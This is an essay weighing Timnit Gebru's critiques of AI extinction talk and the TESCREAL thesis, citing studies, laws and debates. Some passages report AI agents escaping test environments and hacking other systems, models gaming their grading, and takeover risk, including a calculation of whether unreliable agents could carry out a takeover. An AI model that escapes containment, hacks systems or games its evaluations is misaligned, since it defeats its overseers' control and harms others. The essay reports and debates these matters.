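Since then Gebru has usually made four claims together: talk of extinction distracts from present harms, shifts blame from companies to machines, advertises the products, and helps companies write their own rules. These claims require different evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

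### Does it distract?

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook data centers and AI weapons. The harms Gebru listed for The Paper included water use, the taking of artists' and writers' work, and chatbots that hook children.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever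 headlines they saw, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the claim as it applies to the public, but weaker evidence about legislators, journalists and funders, who have to choose what to spend their time and money on. Years of coverage could also have a different effect from a few headlines in a survey.

Gebru can point to at least one expert who ranked concerns like hers below his own. When CNN asked Hinton in 2023 about the concerns that she and others had raised at Google, he said they were not as "existentially serious" as his. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled him calling them "minuscule", which is harsher than what he said.

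In 2025 California passed both SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks from the largest models, and SB 243, which protects children and suicidal users from companion chatbots. One state is weak evidence, but lawmakers there did not have to drop one subject to take up the other.

### Who takes the blame?

Gebru's best evidence here is the Hugging Face incident of 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and onto the internet, and many reports said an AI had gone rogue. Gebru told The Paper that OpenAI had trained the models to exploit security flaws and then tested them without proper isolation, so they did what they had been trained to do. She asked why the testers had not secured the environment. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* likewise calls the incident "a chain of poor human decisions".

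In *The System From Nowhere*, Salvaggio (2026) names this habit of describing AI as a force that arose by itself and leaving out the people who designed it. Gebru worries that a company whose chatbot gives a child dangerous advice will one day excuse itself by blaming the chatbot.

Air Canada has already tried something similar. When its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay. No one involved was talking about extinction, so the excuse doesn't depend on such talk.

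In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

People who fear extinction often want AI companies to be held more responsible. Keep the Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability for makers of highly general, autonomous systems, so a victim would not need to prove that the company had been careless. Gebru is right that "the model escaped" is a poor description of a badly secured test, but the people most worried about escape have mostly not used that description to excuse anyone.

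### Is it advertising?

OpenAI and its rivals took up "AGI" in the 2010s, and it later became "central to their marketing efforts", according to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. Gebru thinks warnings of extinction are part of the same marketing. She told Duran that the companies present themselves as the good guys who will bring utopia if they control the "machine god", and predict an apocalypse if someone else does. Warning that a product could end the world also implies that it is powerful, which is useful to a company seeking investors and defense contracts.

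Musk's behavior fits this account. Gebru told Truthdig that he signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company the next day. She has the timing slightly wrong, but her point holds, because he had registered the company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, nearly two weeks before the date of the letter.

The account fits others less well. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that his company had no plan for making a superintelligence safe. *They Deleted the Brake* (Andreasen, 2026) reports this and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon said the fear was not a marketing stunt and that colleagues expressed more of it in private than in public.

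Some of those giving the starkest warnings have no AI company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). His reason was that training rewards models for high scores, and they are learning to game the grading.

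Gebru told The Paper that she gives no credence to what people leaving these companies say unless they publish their data and code for others to check. That is a fair standard for claims about what a model can do, but it makes less sense for judging whether people believe what they say, because giving up a well-paid job is better evidence of belief than publishing a paper.

Gebru also describes belief in the machine god as a kind of secular religion. If so, the believers are sincere, and "marketing" describes only how their belief helps the companies. It probably does help them at least some of the time. Her stronger claim, that the warnings are a sales tactic, is hard to test because she uses it to explain opposite actions. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had played up the danger because they were about to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not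 to.

### Who writes the rules?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several technology companies announced voluntary safety standards at the White House. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei attended (Goodman 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Gebru called the ceremony a performance. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which companies shape in their own favor the rules meant to restrain them.

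The accord gives her a good deal of support. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies choose the auditors, and their commitments are voluntary and can be withdrawn. Andreasen notes that in February 2026 Anthropic deleted its own promise to stop.

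Worry about catastrophic risk has helped to produce state laws, so talk of extinction does not lead only to self-regulation. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum fine starts at $1 million, which is small for such companies. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

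Amodei himself proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Gebru uses the same phrase, but she thinks the companies want to escape real regulation, whereas Sacks's side usually argues that they want regulation heavy enough to keep smaller rivals out.

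Gebru's complaint is strong against the White House accord but weak against Amodei's plan, unless Amodei is asking for rules he expects never to get. The separate charge about smaller rivals is weaker because New York's revenue threshold exempts small firms from the rules.

Gebru also doubts the outside evaluators. She told The Paper that METR, a nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models, gets money from effective altruists, among them Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. She said the two groups share houses and friends, and marry each other. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, concluding in a review of the company's August 2026 risk report that the report understated how fast AI was speeding up research. That shows some independence from the company, but little from the shared outlook that bothers Gebru, because METR was objecting that Anthropic had made its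 models sound less powerful than they were. Her proposal to bring in experienced cybersecurity auditors would help with this, whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction.

### How much of it is hype?

All four claims are more persuasive if the machines are much weaker than their makers pretend. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, argue that they are in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They call "AI" a marketing term for a jumble of technologies, and they call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". In their view, people who promise paradise and people who fear extinction both overestimate what the machines can do. Gebru still holds this view. In October 2026 she told The Paper that developers had added many extras since GPT-3 but that the underlying models were still stochastic parrots.

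The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had expected models to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September, as he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate hard puzzles. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

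The model could not have been parroting this proof, because nobody had written it before. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the fluency that "Stochastic Parrots" warned about could not have misled anyone here. This meets Gebru's demand for claims that others can check, at least for the result. One can still say that the model understands nothing, but one can no longer infer from this what it will be unable to do.

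Gebru's other complaint, that the systems are unreliable, has held up much better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Most of the errors involved images.

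An AI system can be dangerous because it is unreliable. The Paper's interviewer described to Gebru a case in which a military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer noticed that the report was AI-generated and wrong. Gebru said people trust such a system with such a decision because they believe the myth of the machine god, and that both the company and the users should be held responsible.

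In other cases unreliability is little protection. A hacker whose AI fails nine times out of ten can run it a hundred times, because a successful break-in is easy to recognize, and the same is true of a correct proof. Errors matter more in a long plan where nobody can check the steps along the way. An agent that got each step right 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get ten steps right in a row only about 22% of the time. This is a reason to doubt that today's models could carry out a takeover, but it gets weaker as models become more consistent and better at catching their own mistakes.

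The Hugging Face incident involved both kinds of failure. Gebru is right that OpenAI should have isolated its test, but the poor isolation mattered only because the models were capable enough to use the access it gave them.

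## The TESCREAL argument and its critics

Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can define or test AGI, and they also try to explain why anyone wants to build it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, drafted in 2023 and published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, they trace the wish to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies with roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human species by controlling who has children.

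Torres, who now calls themself an "ardent apostate", once belonged to the movement they attack. They grew up evangelical, left the faith, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). In Sirius's interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalls encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and attacking it in their second published paper before coming around to it. By the early 2010s they were writing about AI alongside some of the field's biggest names.

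The acronym lists the ideologies in roughly chronological order:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind, including aging and death.
- Extropianism is a form of transhumanism, organized around 1990, that looks forward to endless growth in intelligence and lifespan.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that machines will overtake human intelligence, an event called the singularity, and that people should help to bring this about.
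- Cosmism, in the modern version of the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, holds that humans will merge with technology and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism is a community that formed around LessWrong, a web forum the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and tries to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and reason to look for the ways of doing the most good.
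- Longtermism holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

Gebru and Torres make four separate claims about these ideologies: that they descend from eugenics, that they share people and money, that the prejudices of the old eugenicists survive in them, and that they drive the race to build AGI. Critics often attack one of these claims and treat the others as refuted.

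### Descent from eugenics

The paper divides eugenics into two waves, as Jaiswal explains. The first began with Francis Galton and faded in the 1970s. Its followers encouraged people with supposedly good traits to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenics programs. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres count the TESCREAL ideologies as part of it.

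Their main link between the two waves is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Seen & Unseen. Transhumanists also acknowledge Huxley, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best known, quotes the essay in his own history of the movement.

Huxley's connection to the other six ideologies is weaker. Organized transhumanism began about 30 years after his essay. Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* also names a second root, nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, whose founder hoped that science would one day raise the dead. Effective altruists usually trace their ideas to Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief, which has nothing to do with breeding or enhancement. So the historical claim is sound for transhumanism, but it holds for the other ideologies only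 to the extent that they adopted transhumanist ideas, and much of effective altruism adopted very few.

### People and money

Bostrom's career is probably the best evidence for the social claim. In the 1990s he and Yudkowsky both posted to the extropians' mailing list. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. His papers on existential risk became basic texts of longtermism.

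The donors overlap too. The paper's list of wealthy sympathizers includes Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, has put $336 million into AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). An older DAIR page cites a $665 million gift from a cryptocurrency tycoon to the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter.

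Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, thinks the paper turns this overlap into one movement. Brennan's essay, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the concept can help outsiders see assumptions that Silicon Valley's factions share but seldom state, just as a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice that both believe in elections. But Brennan thinks Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

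According to Globaia's summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views they describe, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. But Gebru and Torres also apply the word "TESCREAList" to people who seem to endorse any of the seven. That definition groups a woman who gives a tenth of her salary for malaria nets with a man who has arranged to have his head cryonically preserved, though we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

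Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained on a podcast in 2024 that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. The complaint is fair, but it applies only to the C in the acronym. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism and points out that without it the acronym could be rearranged to spell REALEST. The paper would lose little by dropping the label, but it could not leave out Goertzel, who helped name AGI.

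Eli Sennesh and James Hughes went further in a 2023 essay, calling the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins incompatible philosophies. Hughes has a stake in the dispute, since he co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom and has long argued for a left-wing transhumanism. The two were still disputing the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). "Conspiracy theory" is the wrong name for an argument that rests on published books and public donations and alleges no secret plan. Their point about incompatible philosophies is stronger, because a socialist who wants free life extension for everyone and a libertarian who wants no government may both be transhumanists, and the shared label is almost no help in predicting how either would regulate AI.

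The same people can also be grouped differently. *Muskian Futurism* (Ranger and Ranger, 2025) places Musk in a bundle of futurism, cyber-libertarianism, neo-reaction, white supremacism and personal self-interest. Unlike TESCREAL, this bundle includes a personal motive as well as philosophies.

### Do the old prejudices survive?

Some of the evidence for the moral claim concerns racism and eugenics. In a 1996 email to the extropians' list, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologized in 2023, when he learned that someone was about to publicize the email. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought this would happen so slowly that genetic engineering would overtake it. Gebru and Torres also cite support within the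 movement for Charles Murray, the co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and a preoccupation with IQ that they trace to the first eugenicists. In June 2024, The Guardian reported on a conference at a Berkeley venue run by Habryka's organization. One guest called himself a liberal eugenicist, and several speakers had links to racist or misogynist circles.

These examples show that some influential people held such views and that their communities tolerated them. The paper makes the stronger claim that the attitudes are "pervasive". Establishing that would require knowing how common they are among ordinary members, and whether they are more common there than among, say, economists or software engineers. The worst quotations from leading figures don't show this. Effective altruists have also sent hundreds of millions of dollars to health programs in Africa, which is some evidence against the claim,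 since people who thought African lives worth less would be unlikely to do so.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a separate complaint, that the imagined utopias claim to free all of humanity but rest on an idea of the human that leaves out Black and marginalized people. This could be true even if nobody in the movement were personally a bigot.

Some critics judge the ideologies' present worth by their origins. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think the influence of these ideologies undermines the legitimacy of work on aligning AI with human intentions. This argument fails if it rests on origins alone. DAIR's older page includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, and Galton devised correlation partly to study heredity. Nobody concludes from this that correlation is a bigoted technique, and DAIR's researchers use statistics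 all the time.

An idea's ancestry can still show a critic where to look for faults. Charles Spearman, who built on Galton's work, proposed in 1904 that a single "general intelligence" lies behind people's scores on different tests. Anyone who now ranks humans and machines on one scale of intelligence has inherited this disputed idea and should have to defend it. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, reviews a book that also addresses the eugenic legacy in AI. But a critic has to find the fault in the present idea. With enhancement, much depends on whether people are forced. Transhumanists mostly want people to choose for themselves, while the states that sterilized people gave them no choice. Gebru and Torres doubt that this difference is as great as transhumanists think, and parents under pressure to have a "better" child may not feel very free. That argument is about enhancement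 now, and its merit doesn't depend on transhumanism's link to Huxley.

### The longtermist sum

Torres's main moral objection to longtermism is about arithmetic. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 human lives, most of them simulated on computers. About 1.3 billion people live in poverty today. Torres asks what happens if one compares benefits to these two groups by expected value, multiplying the size of each benefit by its probability.

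Suppose a donor could lift all 1.3 billion people out of poverty for certain. Count that generously, as if it were worth 1.3 billion whole lives. The alternative is a project that slightly raises the probability of the huge future. The two are equal when

probability × 10^58 = 1.3 × 10^9,

so the project needs to change the probability by only 1.3 × 10^-49, a decimal point followed by 48 zeros and then 13. A project with a one in a billion billion chance of securing that future would be worth 10^40 lives, or nearly 10^31 times as much as ending poverty. Doubts about Bostrom's estimate hardly help. If there were only one chance in a billion that it was right, the project would still win by a factor of more than 10^21.

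The sum treats a life that is never lived as a loss comparable to a death. Many philosophers deny this, since a person who never exists misses nothing. The sum also counts every possible outcome, however improbable.

Longtermists disagree about the second assumption. Bostrom published a similar calculation in 2013, but in 2009 he had written a paper about Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named. In it, a mugger without a weapon promises a fantastically large reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, expected value favors handing over the wallet, even if the chance of receiving the reward is tiny. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), accepts that such tiny chances can outweigh a certain good. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who made the best-known case for a strong form of longtermism, treat reliance on tiny chances as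 one of the places where their argument might fail. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that a theory must let minute chances of enormous gains override any sure thing, sometimes refuse enormous gains to avoid a minute extra risk, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Brennan therefore objects that Torres presents a paradox as if it were a policy. Philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases, and effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train" before an argument reaches a monstrous conclusion. Large funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan is right about most of them, but Bankman-Fried, who gave large sums to longtermist causes, was willing to follow such arguments further. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him if he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance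 of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. He said he would, with some qualifications. Ten rounds would raise the expected number of Earths by about 22% but leave roughly one chance in 840 that anything survived. Most effective altruists condemned his fraud once it was exposed, but the reasoning can still be harmful when someone with billions to spend acts on it.

The sum also matters less to the debate about AI than Torres suggests. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected loss is 800 million existing people, which is reason enough to care without counting simulated lives. Brennan says the dispute is really about facts, since whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years. That seems right about most people who now fear AI, though longtermist philosophy did much to persuade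 donors to take up the subject when the danger looked remote.

Brennan spends much of the essay on Torres's other writings, including calls to halt technological innovation and economic growth, and asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. The question is a good challenge to those calls, but Gebru and Torres's paper argues for well-scoped technology, and none of its four claims requires giving up such machines.

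### Accelerationists and "doomers"

The people in the bundle are often bitter enemies. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky think superintelligent AI would kill everyone and want governments to stop it. Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that the investor Marc Andreessen has called deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate in April 2026, Andreessen blamed the preachers of "an apocalypse cult".

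Torres calls the dispute between effective altruists and effective accelerationists a family quarrel. In Torres's view, both sides expect machines far more intelligent than people and hope that our descendants, perhaps no longer biological, will settle the galaxy, but they disagree about when it will be safe to begin. DAIR quotes Torres's conclusion that the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical". Accelerationists declared "no affinity for biological humans" on an early website. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

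Brennan replied in the same article that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates expect it to kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Brennan also found it absurd to call Yudkowsky pro-extinction, since he is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have met. Brennan and Torres mean different things by survival. Brennan would consider a computer copy with Brennan's memories and personality to be Brennan, while Torres thinks a world of such copies would have no people in it.

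Torres makes a good case about the distant future but a poor one about politics. Legislators have to decide whether to allow the next large training run, and Yudkowsky and Andreessen hold opposite views on this question. Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research, agrees with Yudkowsky on it.

### What drives the race?

Torres has worded the causal claim in different ways. In the 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, they called the ideologies "a central reason" why OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying to build AGI. In the 2024 paper, the ideologies "drive the AGI race", and in the newer encyclopedia entry, the race "emerged out of" the movement. A movement can start a race without sustaining it, so these claims need different evidence.

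There is good evidence for the argument's account of how the pursuit of AGI began. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in 2007. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested the term and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He and Demis Hassabis met Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized. Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, many of them had ties to effective altruism, and their early money came from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

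Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL argument "is highly polemical" and ignores other strands in AI's history. He also said that Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them, which discourages scholars from engaging with the argument. Torres replied that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder", that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and "often racist", and that the term is new and increasingly used. These replies don't address Lazar's objection about history. Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, and in 1955 the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, proposed to simulate every feature of intelligence. Both came before Huxley's essay. By the 1990s, though, most researchers had settled for narrower tasks, and the people Torres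 describes did a lot to revive the older ambition.

Profit explains the present race better than these beliefs do. The religion scholar Robert Geraci, in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, observes that quasi-religious talk about AI has changed little since he began to study it, but 20 years ago it made hardly any money. If the beliefs stayed much the same while spending rose sharply, something else must account for most of the increase. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023, nearly 40 times what AlgorithmWatch counts for Open Philanthropy's safety grants. A share of the office software market was reason enough for Microsoft to invest, even without any belief in a posthuman future.

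Rivalry also helps explain the pursuit of AGI. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to come anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. *Whose Safety?* argues that the threat of apocalypse drives the quest to build AGI first, and the email fits that argument, but a company worried only about its profits would also want to beat Google. Governments want to stay ahead of each other for military and economic reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, has made AGI its stated goal without any known influence from Oxford philosophers.

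Shared beliefs are also a poor explanation because they have led people in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute used its money to campaign for a pause in AI development. Yudkowsky helped to inspire OpenAI and now wants to shut such companies down. Something besides the ideology has to explain why some believers build AI while others protest against it, and salaries, investors and competitors are obvious candidates.

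Crary (2026), a philosopher hostile to effective altruism, calls longtermism the AI companies' "main ideological instrument". This differs from Torres's theory, because an instrument serves aims the companies already have. Both theories could be partly true if sincere believers founded the companies and the companies later found the belief useful. But if profit and rivalry now sustain the race, persuading the founders to give up longtermism would do little to slow it, because their investors would still want a return and a rival would hire their engineers.
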